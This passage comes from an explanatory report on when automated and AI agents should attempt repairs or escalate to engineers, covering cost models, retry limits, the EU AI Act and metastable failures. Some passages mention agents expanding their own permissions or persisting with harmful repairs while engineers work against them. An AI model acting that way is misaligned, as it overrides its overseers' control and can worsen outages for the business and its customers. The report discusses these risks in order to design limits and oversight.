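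The agent also mustn't be able to expand its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents edit a user's project files without asking. It requires approval for writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because these could change the agent's own permission settings.

Sometimes the refusal is a mistake, for example because a password has expired. The agent should report the refusal and let the owner renew access, since the agent may not be able to tell an expired permission from a withdrawn one.

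### Calculating whether to wait

The agent may not make a repair it lacks permission for, however urgent the fault. The other criteria can be weighed against each other. Suppose a fault costs the shop £100 a minute, and an engineer would fix it 15 minutes after being paged. The agent has a repair that takes one minute and fails 30% of the time. In 5% of cases it also does lasting damage worth £20,000, such as corrupted order records. The system pages the engineer when the agent starts, so if the repair fails, the shop waits another 14 minutes.

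| Choice | Harm during the repair | Harm while waiting for the engineer | Lasting damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the engineer | None | 15 × £100 = £1,500 | None | £1,500 |
| Try the risky repair | £100 | 30% × 14 × £100 = £420 | 5% × £20,000 = £1,000 | £1,520 |
| Try a reversible version | £100 | £420 | 1% × £20,000 = £200 | £720 |

The risky repair works 70% of the time and is still slightly worse than waiting. Making it more reliable would help less than making it reversible. If it never failed but kept the same 5% risk of damage, it would cost £1,100, compared with £720 for the reversible version that fails 30% of the time. In this example, the shop should pay for a tested backup before a better agent.

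More generally, let h be the harm per minute, H the human response time, a the length of the repair, f its chance of failing, d the chance of lasting damage and D the size of that damage. The repair is worth trying when

d × D < h × (1 − f) × (H − a)

The right-hand side is £980 here, so the repair is worth trying if the chance of damage is below 4.9%.

If the reversible repair fails 90% of the time because the fault is new, the repair's expected cost rises to £1,560 and waiting is cheaper again. Waiting also costs less when the system has a good safe state. The shop loses only £40 a minute when it stops charging cards, so a 15-minute wait would cost £600. The agent should then attempt a repair only if the chance of damage is below about 2%.

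Paging the engineer at the start is worth more when the repair is slow. If the system paged only after a one-minute repair had failed, the average cost would rise by £30. With a ten-minute repair it would rise by £300, and a series of failed repairs would add further delay. But 70% of early pages would be needless. For the one-minute repair, early paging saves money only if a needless call costs less than about £43, and a call at three in the morning probably costs more. For the ten-minute repair the limit is about £430. It may therefore be reasonable to delay the page for a one-minute repair, but not for a ten-minute one.

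The chance of lasting damage is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because damage is rare. A company needs 59 repairs in a row without damage to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Few companies will have run the same repair on the same service that many times, so most will have to rely on test systems and on a backup they know they can restore.

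### How recent systems sort their actions

Most published schemes are simpler than this calculation and give each kind of action a fixed level of approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical one with three tiers. The agent takes routine, reversible actions alone. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier works for someone at a keyboard, but if the engineer is asleep, the agent would go ahead without anyone having seen the notice.

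Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes a system in live use. It classes actions as read-only, low-risk changes, high-risk changes or destructive. A separate scale sets how much the agent may do without a person:

- Level 0: the agent suggests an action and a human carries it out.
- Level 1: the agent acts after a human approves.
- Level 2: the agent acts alone and a human reviews the action afterwards.
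- Level 3: the agent acts without human involvement in approved categories of incident.
- Level 4: the agent can also refine its own procedures.

To move up a level, an agent must maintain good results for a minimum period. The measures include how often it resolves incidents correctly or makes needless repairs, and how often people override it. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, the system automatically lowers its level for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Using the fault history to set levels by kind of incident is sensible, because an agent may be excellent at restarting routers and poor at diagnosing overloaded links.

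Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without a human, in minutes where people had taken hours. It made needless repairs in under 5% of cases, and none of those affected customers. These results show that the approach can work on a large commercial network, but Malik gives neither the number of incidents nor the results for each level. Because the 90% covers only faults that the engineers already understood, it provides little evidence about the faults for which escalation matters most.

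Eshun and colleagues propose a stricter policy for data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and transform a company's data. Their example has four actions:

| Action | Risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a task | Low | The agent, at most five times a day per pipeline |
| Reload a missing section of data | Medium | One human approver, and only if the agent's confidence in its diagnosis is at least 0.8 |
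| Roll back a release | Medium | One human approver |
| Change the structure of a database | High | A human, who also makes the change |

Anything that deletes data also needs a human. An engineer can read the policy in a minute and a simple program can enforce it, but it doesn't account for how quickly harm is growing. Under these rules, the shop's agent would have needed approval for the rollback that ended the first incident. If the engineer had taken eight minutes to answer, the fault would have lasted more than twice as long. A rollback that has passed its tests could reasonably move to the low tier when payments are failing, and stay in the medium tier when the fault can wait until morning.

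*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends limiting approval requests by blocking dangerous actions outright and allowing low-risk ones automatically, so that people review only the rest. It sorts actions by how easily they can be reversed and how much damage they would do if wrong.

### Should an agent be the first responder?

In August 2026 two software engineers disagreed about how much incident response AI agents should handle. Tane (2026) argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies should send alerts to AI agents first. The agents would investigate, fix what they could, and page a human only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company, polylane, around the idea.

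Companies set their alarm thresholds high because each alarm may wake someone, so they ignore small warning signs until these become large faults. If an agent can investigate an alarm for almost nothing, the company can run thousands of checks instead of the fifty it runs now. The shop might then have noticed a slight slowdown at the card processor an hour before payments began to fail.

In a reply the next day, Hochstein expects some companies to follow the advice and the agents to fix many incidents, but worries about the rare complex incident that an agent can't handle. Tane expects the agent to recognise such an incident and page someone, but Hochstein expects it to try a repair and make things worse. The people who arrive must then understand both the original fault and what the agent has done to the system. They may even have to work against the agent while it keeps attempting repairs.

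The disagreement between Hochstein and Tane depends on whether the agent can tell, before it acts, that it can't fix a fault. Tests by Clark and colleagues support Hochstein on this point, since agents often began with a wrong diagnosis and sometimes repaired the fault anyway. An agent that repairs ordinary faults despite a wrong diagnosis gets no practice at stopping. Malik's results support Tane on familiar faults, which Hochstein doesn't dispute.

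Hochstein's objection can be tested by changing the earlier calculation, which assumed that a failed repair doesn't slow the engineer down. If it does, trying the reversible repair is still better than waiting unless each failure adds more than 26 minutes to the engineer's work. A failed restart is unlikely to add that much, but a failed repair in which an agent changed a dozen settings quite possibly could.

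Rare disasters can also cancel out many small savings. Suppose the shop has 1,000 incidents a year, and the agent saves £780 on each of 990. It loses money overall only if it adds an average of more than about £77,000 to the cost of each of the other ten. That is unlikely for a small shop, but at a bank or a cloud provider, one bad incident could cost far more than all the savings, and years of good averages wouldn't reveal the risk.

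Some of the practical advice on each side is compatible. Tane suggests starting with the noisiest alarm and a read-only agent, then comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Tane also wants many fixes proposed as code changes for an engineer to accept or reject. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement, with a published kit that sets up a read-only agent to diagnose and escalate faults. A read-only agent can't make the incident worse by attempting a repair, which removes most of Hochstein's objection. The shop still has to wait for a person to make the repair, although a good diagnosis could shorten the 15 minutes.

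There is a stronger case for letting an agent act first only when the fault is familiar, the repair is reversible and affects little of the system, the number of attempts is strictly limited, and an engineer can switch the agent off. Tane's rule of paging someone only when the agent can't work out the fault relies too much on the agent's own assessment of whether it has understood the problem.

### What the EU AI Act requires

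The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers intervention and resilience for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An AI controller that protects a power grid could count as high-risk, but the shop's repair agent probably wouldn't.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). They must be able to monitor it for anomalies and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state, so an off switch that leaves a car in a motorway lane would not be enough.

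The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so automatic protection can still act in milliseconds. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also doesn't require the system to call a person when its own repair fails, and it sets no deadline for a response, so a company could install the stop button without having anyone available to press it.

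Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and companies must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*), so a fail-safe plan is one permitted method but not a separate obligation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

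Neither article applies yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

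Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month. Until the others appear, companies have to decide for themselves how quickly a stop button must work and what counts as a safe state.

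## How many times should a system try to repair itself?

The shop's agent was limited to three recovery attempts. A company can calculate a limit like this from its own costs. Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is permanent, so the next retry is less likely to work.

### A rule for when to stop

Suppose 90% of the shop's faults are transient, a retry clears a transient fault 70% of the time, and a retry never clears a permanent fault. After k failed attempts, the chance that the fault is transient is

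0.9 × 0.3^k / (0.9 × 0.3^k + 0.1)

The chance that the next attempt works is 0.7 times this figure.

Each attempt at the reversible repair in the earlier calculation costs £300, including the risk of lasting damage. A handover means waiting for the engineer, which costs £1,500, five times as much as an attempt.

If an attempt costs 1, a handover costs 5, and the next attempt works with probability p, then trying once more and handing over only if that fails costs 1 + 5 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of handing over immediately when p is above 0.2. Because p falls after every failure, the system can stop trying the first time p drops below 0.2.

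| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the fault is transient | Chance that the next attempt works | Average total cost if the system always stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 63% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 51% | 2.85 |
| 2 | 45% | 31% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 2.17 |
| 4 | 7% | 5% | 2.21 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.5% | 2.29 |

The shop should therefore allow three attempts, though any limit from two to five keeps the average cost within 6% of the minimum. Allowing no attempts or unlimited attempts is much worse. With a limit of 100, the average cost would be 11.8, nearly all of it from retrying permanent faults.

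The number of attempts the rule allows rises slowly with the cost of a handover. If a handover costs only 2, because the engineer is already at a desk, the rule allows two attempts. It allows four if the cost is 10 and six if the cost is 100.

The cost of an attempt can matter more. If the chance of lasting damage is 5% instead of 1%, an attempt costs £1,100 and would need a 73% chance of working to be worthwhile, so the agent shouldn't try at all. The mix of faults matters too. If only half the faults are transient, the rule allows one attempt.

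A company can check the rule against its incident log without estimating either percentage. It needs to find the faults that remained after two repair attempts and count how often a third attempt fixed them. With the figures above, 1,000 incidents would include 181 such faults, and the third attempt would fix 57 of them.

### When attempts are not independent

The rule assumes that every retry has a fresh 70% chance of clearing a transient fault. Suppose instead that a retry works only if the fault has already gone, and that 70% of transient faults last less than a second while the rest last several minutes. Three retries within two seconds then give no more information than one. After they fail, the rule gives a 20% chance that the fault is transient, but the true chance is still 73%. The system would call an engineer for a fault that will probably end by itself. Waiting a few minutes before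 the next retry would be better than retrying at once or giving up.

Repairs by an AI agent can also fail together because they rely on the same diagnosis. In the shop's second incident, all three repairs assumed that the fault was inside the payment service. Once the rollback had failed, the other two were much less likely to work than the table suggests. It would have been better to require a new diagnosis after the first failure and to limit the number of repairs based on the same diagnosis.

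An attempt can also reduce the next one's chances, as when retries keep an overloaded service overloaded.

### Power-line reclosers and lockout

Power companies have limited automatic retries for about a century. A recloser is a circuit breaker that disconnects a power line when it detects a fault, waits, and reconnects it. If the fault has cleared, as when a branch touches the line and falls off, the power stays on. Otherwise, the recloser disconnects the line again.

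Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, describe a common recloser setting called "four trips to lockout", in which the recloser disconnects the line up to four times and reconnects it up to three times. They mention studies in which three reconnections cleared as many as 90% of faults, close to the 88% that three attempts clear in the shop's table. They warn that these studies are decades old and may no longer hold.

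The first two of the four trips are fast, and the other two are deliberately delayed. SEL, which makes protective relays, explains that a fast trip interrupts the fault before a fuse further along the line melts. If the fault persists, a slower trip gives the fuse time to melt, which cuts off only the affected branch. The later attempts test whether cutting off that branch is enough to keep power on in the rest of the line. A self-healing shop could similarly retry a payment method once, then switch off only that method if it fails again.

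Waiting between attempts helps make them independent. A fault can leave the air around a conductor unable to insulate it, so reconnecting too early fails even if the branch has gone. PAC Basics' *How Do Reclosers Work?* gives the usual formula for the minimum wait as 10.5 + V/34.5 cycles, where V is the line's voltage in kilovolts. This is about a fifth of a second for a 34.5-kilovolt line on a 60-hertz grid. In practice, the wait is up to 5 seconds before the first reconnection, 10 to 20 before the second, and 10 to 30 before the third. These waits also give branches and animals time to fall clear.

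After the last trip, the recloser goes into lockout. According to Schneider Electric's *Automatic Reclose Sequence*, it can no longer close automatically, but a person can still close it, on site or remotely. If the line trips again soon after a person closes it, the recloser goes straight back to lockout, as PAC Basics explains. The person's reset therefore allows one try, not the full allowance. The shop could adopt the same rule and give the agent no new attempts if the timeouts return within ten minutes of the engineer ending an emergency.

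Engineers decide how many times a power line should try to reconnect after a fault according to the fault's likely cause. A relay manual on ManualsLib recommends one attempt in most cases, because most arcing faults end after it, and more where wind or similar causes are common. T&D World reports that power companies in towns often allow no attempts when a sensitive detector trips the line because current is leaking to earth. The likely cause is a cable on the ground, which could electrocute somebody if the line were reconnected.

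Some companies also switch off reconnection in hot, dry and windy weather, when a spark could start a wildfire. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe a failing cable fitting that produced 79 brief surges over six and a half months, all of which ended by themselves. Three happened while the cautious settings were on, and each cut off 1,900 customers. Company procedures may then require a crew to inspect the whole line, which can take hours, and here there was nothing to find. A limit of zero retries can still be right when a retry could start a fire, but it turns some transient faults into long outages.

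### When the limit itself fails

The mechanism that limits repair attempts can itself break. Wischkaemper and colleagues found twelve cases in which reclosers kept tripping and reconnecting dozens or hundreds of times. One did so about 320 times in 22 minutes, and another did so 1,100 times. In most cases, the company didn't know. The likely cause was a broken lockout mechanism in older hydraulic reclosers, which usually have no way to report their activity. The researchers saw the pattern only because they had separate recording equipment at the substations.

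NERC's *Breaker Failure due to Multiple Reclose Attempts* (2019) describes another example. NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. A circuit breaker closed again by itself because its mechanism lacked the required gap of 2 to 4 millimetres. This happened only after a trip, a reconnection and a second trip, the sequence that a permanent fault produces, so opening and closing the breaker once would not have revealed the problem.

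In the shop, the monitor should therefore use its own record of changes to the payment service to count the agent's repairs. If only the agent keeps count, a crash or a lost conversation history could reset the count to zero. Tests of the budget also need to run until they reach the limit, because a test that stops after one successful repair would pass even if the lockout didn't work.

### Restart limits in software

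Erlang, a programming language first built for telephone exchanges, has limits very similar to a recloser's. A program called a supervisor watches other programs and restarts any that crash. Erlang's *OTP Design Principles* defines the restart limit with two numbers, MaxR and MaxT. If more than MaxR restarts occur within MaxT seconds, the supervisor stops all the programs under it and then itself. The supervisor one level up must then either restart the whole group or stop as well. By default, the limit is one restart in five seconds.

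This passes the problem up to a supervisor that can reset more of the system. If the cause is corrupted data shared by several programs, restarting one program won't help, but restarting the group might. None of this alerts a person, however, unless the company adds that step at the top level.

Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers across many servers, slows its restarts of a crashing container but never stops them. The wait between restarts starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, up to five minutes, a method called exponential back-off. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to change these settings, a container that crashes ten seconds after every start restarts about ten times in the first half-hour. After that, it restarts about every five minutes. A sample listing in Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* shows a program with 200 restarts in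 a little over two days.

Back-off makes sense when attempts use few resources and do no harm, because the fault may end on its own days later. It also protects the server from a program that restarts in a tight loop, which was its original purpose. It doesn't set a point for escalating to a human, so the company needs a separate alarm, for example after the fifth restart.

The waits can also keep a program idle for up to five minutes after a shared network recovers. In AI training, one stopped program can hold up a job that runs on many machines. *KEP-4603* therefore proposes waits that start at one second and grow to no more than one minute. Restarting programs sooner risks adding load. In a test with 110 programs that crashed and restarted immediately, processor use rose tenfold in the software that runs the containers and doubled in the cluster's central server.

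Kubernetes' *Container Restarts* describes the faster schedule as an experimental option that is off by default. Kubernetes 1.35 also lets a company restart a container only if it exits with particular error codes. A program could use one code for a lost connection and another for an invalid settings file, so that Kubernetes restarts the container only after a lost connection.

### Counters that reset too soon

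Most of these limits use a counter that resets after a period without failures. Otherwise, a service that needed one restart a month would reach a three-restart limit in three months. But if each repair works briefly, the counter may reset before the next failure and never reach the limit.

Rackspace's *CrashLoopBackOff in Kubernetes* describes a container that crashes every 12 minutes. Kubernetes clears the restart delay after ten minutes of running, so the delay never grows, the status that shows repeated crashes never appears, and an alarm based on that status never goes off. Under Erlang's default limit, a program that crashes every six seconds can restart 14,400 times a day. Schneider Electric's recloser controller has a reset time of 3 to 180 seconds, so a branch that touches the line every four minutes starts a new reclosing sequence each time.

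The same could happen in the shop. A restart that helps for eleven minutes would meet the ten-minute exit condition and return the shop to the normal phase. If this also resets the recovery budget, the agent can keep restarting the payment service all day, and customers will lose payments about every twelve minutes.

The usual remedy is a second limit over a longer period. An ABB reclosing relay can cap the number of reconnections within a window of up to 250 minutes and raise an alarm when the cumulative total gets too high. The shop can base its limit on past incidents. If the payment service needs an automatic restart about once a week, chance alone would produce three in one day only about once every six years, so a daily limit of two would cause few needless calls to staff.

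It also helps to define success by how long a repair lasts. In *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*, Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues used three months of logs from about 2,000 Microsoft machines to estimate how long machines stayed usable after each kind of repair. They then looked for warning signals that predicted a short-lived repair. These signals led them to two causes that counting more attempts would not have revealed. One signal, which predicted failure with 98% accuracy, came from a faulty sensor. Another pointed to an easy repair that kept failing because of a mistake in the repair instructions.

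### Three attempts at three layers

Retry limits can also multiply when several layers of a system each retry. Suppose the checkout page tries each payment three times. For each try, the payment service calls the card processor's software library three times, and for each of those calls, the library contacts the processor three times. One payment can then produce 27 calls to the processor, although every layer has a limit of three. At 100 payments a minute, a failing processor could receive 2,700 calls a minute.

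Erlang's supervisors multiply restarts in the same way. With three levels of supervisors, each limited to ten restarts, a program that crashes immediately can start 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 times before the top level gives up. With the default of one restart, it can start eight times. This may explain the low default, which Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes as safe for most systems "even with deep supervision hierarchies".

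The simplest fix is to allow retries at only one layer. In the shop this should be the payment service, because it can check whether the first charge went through. If several layers must retry, each request can carry the number of attempts left, and each layer subtracts the attempts it uses. Agents add a layer that is easy to overlook. An agent may run a failed command three times without knowing that the command already makes three attempts each time it runs.

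A software circuit breaker limits the total number of attempts across all requests. It counts failed calls to one service, such as the card processor, and opens when there are too many. Further calls then fail immediately without reaching the processor. After perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through. If that works, normal traffic resumes; if not, the breaker stays open for another 30 seconds. Unlike a recloser in lockout, it keeps testing for recovery without a person. That suits a processor that will probably recover by itself, but the company still needs to limit how long the breaker can stay open before someone is alerted.

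### Repair ladders

When a repair fails, a system can try a stronger one instead of repeating much the same attempt. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) proposes restarting the smallest suspect part of an internet service first, then progressively larger parts. This limits the disruption if the small restart works and gives the system something new to try if it doesn't.

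Microsoft used a ladder of this kind in Autopilot, which managed data centres with tens of thousands of computers. Isard's paper *Autopilot* lists four possible responses to an error: do nothing, reboot the computer, erase and reinstall its software, or replace it. The choice depends on the error and on the computer's recent repair history. A computer with one application error after weeks without trouble may get no repair. Repeated errors in a short time lead to a reboot, then reinstallation, and eventually replacement. A fatal disk error leads immediately to replacement.

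After Autopilot repairs a computer, the computer goes on probation. It is considered healthy again only if it goes long enough without errors, and if it stays on probation too long, Autopilot tries another repair. Autopilot keeps a computer's repair history through a brief recovery, which largely avoids the problem of a counter that resets too soon. Planned software updates also put computers on probation, but errors caused by the updates don't count against a computer's history.

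Autopilot also limits how many computers can be under repair at once. If a faulty health check reports every computer as broken, the limit prevents Autopilot from rebooting them all together. The shop's recovery budget should also limit how many servers can restart at once, because restarting one server three times is a nuisance, but restarting all of them together stops all payments.

Autopilot's handover to technicians can be slow. They replace dead computers every week or two, and the other computers do the work in the meantime. A company with only two payment servers would have to call someone much sooner.

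Under the stopping rule, each step of a ladder should have its own limit. Shani and Meek's *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* gives typical times of 5 seconds to restart a program, 10 minutes to reboot a computer and 2 hours to reinstall it. If the next step always works, another restart is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 5/600, or about 0.8%, while another reboot needs a chance above 10/120, or about 8%. A limit of three attempts at every step is simple to remember but unlikely to be right for both restarts and reboots.

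Shani and Meek tested this in simulation. They started with a policy of three attempts at each step and used its logs to learn a better one. Their method assigns a probability to each possible fault, updates the probabilities after every repair, and chooses the repair with the lowest expected total cost. It reduced costs by about 20% in the smallest simulation and by up to 37% in larger ones.

Their model assumes that a repair can remove faults but never create them, and that a fault on one machine can't spread to another. Rebooting a machine in a large data centre fits these assumptions fairly well. But an agent that edits settings on a running payment service can create faults that spread, so its learned policy would need to account for the damage its repairs can do.

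### Budgets for AI agents

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, apply these ideas to agents that use tools such as search and databases. Their orchestrator, the program that runs the agent's steps, looks for signs of failure, infers the type of failure and selects a repair. It then checks the result and records what it did. The types and repairs are fixed in advance:

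| Type of failure | Repairs | When to escalate or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool times out or is unavailable | Wait and retry; use an equivalent tool; plan around it | Timeouts continue, or there is no substitute |
| Invalid arguments in a call | Correct the arguments; generate the call again | The tool keeps rejecting them |
| Malformed or incomplete output | Request corrected output; use another tool | The output is still invalid |
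| Wrong tool | Replan the step; choose another tool | The agent keeps choosing badly |
| Outdated or insufficient information | Search again; use another source | The evidence is still too weak |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source; ask for clarification | The conflict outlasts the budget |
| Answer fails a check | Find evidence; rewrite the answer from it | The answer still fails |
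| Repeated actions without progress | End the loop; replan from a stable point; reduce the service; escalate | The budget is used up |

The recovery budget is a list of separate allowances. In the general design these are for attempts, time, cost and recovery depth. The version they built counts retries, new plans, tool substitutions and switches to another model, along with time and cost. After each repair R, the remaining budget is

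B_new = B_old − ΔB(R)

where ΔB(R) is what the repair used. Failed repairs count in full. The orchestrator prefers cheap, local repairs and replans the whole task only when these aren't enough.

Separate limits on attempts, time and cost are useful because a limit on attempts alone can still allow slow or expensive repairs. Three restarts might take the shop three minutes, but three ten-minute repairs would take half an hour, while customers kept losing payments.

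Babu and Agrawal tested the orchestrator on 100 invented tasks, such as looking up an order and estimating its delivery. They injected seven types of fault, including timeouts, outdated information and changed data formats. They set the chance of a fault at each tool step at six levels, from zero to 50%, and ran each method on every task three times per level.

The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of tasks correctly. Retrying failed calls achieved 94.5%, and starting over with a new plan achieved 93.8%. An agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, without an explicit diagnosis or budget, achieved 94.1%. A fixed sequence of steps with no recovery completed 70.1%. At the two highest fault levels, the self-healing orchestrator achieved 97.3%, compared with 86.7% for retrying.

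Self-healing averaged 3.25 calls per task, compared with 2.24 for retrying and 3.63 for replanning. Most of the difference between self-healing and retrying was a verification call on each task.

A separate experiment gave three of the methods the same number of recovery attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Self-healing | Full replanning | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
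| 3 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

One repair chosen by diagnosing the failure did about as well as two plain retries, and three such repairs did as well as five retries. Diagnosis therefore helps most when attempts are expensive or risky and the limit on attempts has to be low.

When Babu and Agrawal removed parts of the orchestrator, they found that matching the repair to the fault mattered most. Removing either the step that classifies faults or the targeted repairs lowered the success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%. Removing the activity records didn't affect success, although an engineer taking over would find them useful. Removing the verifier, which checks results, also had no effect, because these faults all produced visible errors. A looser budget raised the success rate to 100%.

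In the silent-failure experiment, tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong results. Methods without a verifier gave undetected wrong answers in 13.2 to 17.6% of cases. The self-healing orchestrator had the highest rate when its verifier was off and no silent failures when it was on. A recovery budget can't help with an undetected fault, because the system never starts a repair.

However, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well a real verifier would work, because the verifier in the experiment used the tasks' own success criteria, which a company won't have for most real requests. The shop can check that the amount charged matches the order, but it has no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of why payments are slow.

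The benchmark also can't show when an agent should stop. Each attempt in the simulator has a fresh chance of a fault, so repeating a call can succeed even when the fault would normally be permanent. Plain retries succeeded in 62.7% of runs with a changed data format, although a real format change would persist on the next call. This is also why five retries reached 99.2%. In the shop's example, where one fault in ten is permanent, no number of retries could get above 90%. Because the score counts only completed tasks, an agent would get no credit for correctly handing an impossible one to a human.

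Babu and Agrawal wrote both the tasks and the repair rules, which may favour their method. The simulated tools behave predictably, and nearly all only look up information or calculate, so repeating a call does no damage. For purchases and other actions with lasting effects, Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks, possibly including human confirmation. One such check is to make requests idempotent, meaning that sending one twice has the same effect as sending it once. The shop could give each payment a unique number and have the card processor ignore duplicates.

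In another small test, a live language model chose the tools and wrote the answers. All three recovery methods completed every task, so the test couldn't rank them. The orchestrator completed 30 of 30 runs with the verifier on and 29 with it off. That is too few runs to conclude much about the verifier's effect on success, but they do show that the orchestrator can run with a real model.

### A shared budget for many agents

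A retry limit for each task doesn't cap the total number of retries when many agents run at once. Suppose the shop has 200 agents answering payment questions, and each may retry a call to the card processor three times. If the processor fails, they can send 600 extra calls without any agent exceeding its limit.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends retry budgets at two levels. The first caps retries within a single agent's run. The second is a shared circuit breaker that counts all the agents' retries together and rejects new ones when the shared budget runs out. The count has to be in a fast shared database because each agent doesn't have access to the others' retry counts.

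AWS also recommends deciding whether a failure is retryable before using either budget. Temporary outages and rate limits usually are, but invalid inputs, failed logins and refused permissions aren't, because the same call will fail again. For retryable failures, the agents should wait longer after each attempt and add a random delay. Without the random delay, 200 agents that failed together would retry together, and the processor would get another burst of calls just as it was recovering.

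AWS advises switching to a fallback or to human review when the retries run out. With a shared budget, all 200 agents can run out in the same minute, and 200 separate requests for help would overwhelm the engineer. The shop should group these requests into one incident, since they have the same cause, and page the engineer once. It should also give each outside service its own shared budget, so that a broken card processor doesn't use up the retries agents need for sending email.

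## How can automated recovery make a failure worse?

If 200 agents retry at the same time, they can keep a card processor overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Repair software can also have its own faults, remove healthy servers, delete something it can't quickly rebuild, or use up the power and time that rescuers need.

### When recovery work keeps the system down

Suppose the card processor can handle 150 calls a minute from the shop, and customers make 100 payments a minute. Each call from the checkout page times out after five seconds, and the page tries each payment up to three times. The processor can't detect these timeouts, so it works through every call in order of arrival. One day it slows to 60 calls a minute for ten minutes.

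| Period | Calls the processor can handle per minute | Calls arriving per minute | Calls waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| During the slowdown (10 minutes) | 60 | 300 | About 2,400 |
| The next 10 minutes | 150 | 300 | About 3,900 |

Within half a minute, calls are waiting longer than five seconds, so every call times out and every payment produces three calls. When the processor returns to full speed, 300 calls a minute are still arriving. The processor handles only calls that the checkout page has abandoned, and some of these charge a customer twice. The queue will keep growing until somebody intervenes.

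Bronson and colleagues named this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger overloads the system, and a sustaining effect, here the retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a condition that rules it out. The normal load must stay below

C / (w_L × w_C)

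where C is the normal capacity, w_L is the most that the sustaining effect can multiply the load, and w_C is the most that it can divide the capacity. In the shop, w_L is 3 and w_C is 1, so the limit is 50 payments a minute. With the 27 calls per payment that three layers of retries can produce, the limit would be below six.

Companies usually run above this limit on purpose, because staying below it requires expensive spare capacity. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, it can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle, and its answers may come too late to refill the cache.

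Above the limit, a small difference in the trigger can decide whether the system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers at about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. The database recovered when they cut the main server's processing power by 80% for nine seconds, but after a ten-second cut it was still failing at the end of the 500-second test. Clients were making about 20,000 attempts a second, and only 600 succeeded. With 30% less traffic, the database also recovered from the ten-second cut.

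They also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures at organisations of all sizes, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. Public reports mostly cover severe outages, so these figures don't show how common the smaller cases are.

A metastable failure can mislead an agent that has made the right diagnosis. If a bad release triggered the overload and the agent rolls the release back, the overload persists because the retries continue. The agent may conclude that it was wrong about the release and start changing other things. It should instead check whether load is still above normal after the trigger is gone and, if so, reduce the load.

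In the example, cutting traffic to 40 payments a minute would clear the 2,400 waiting calls in 80 minutes. The shop's emergency phase, which stops card payments completely, would clear them in 16. It would start when doubtful payments reached the limit of 300, about three minutes into the slowdown, with only about 700 calls waiting.

Reducing load doesn't always end a failure. During a load test at Twitter, a growing queue made the service spend more time cleaning up its memory, which slowed it and lengthened the queue further. Engineers cut the load below its pre-test level, but requests kept failing until the engineers restarted the service.

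Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that the order of work matters more than the amount. In their simulation, a server handles 35 requests per time step, 30 arrive, and clients retry every four steps. A long enough surge starts a backlog that never clears. Either exponential back-off or serving original requests before retries prevents this. They note that limiting the number of retries doesn't by itself remove the risk of such a backlog, so a recovery budget also needs one of these measures. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing models with simulators and emulated services to find out how close a service is to this kind of failure.

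### The AWS outage of October 2025

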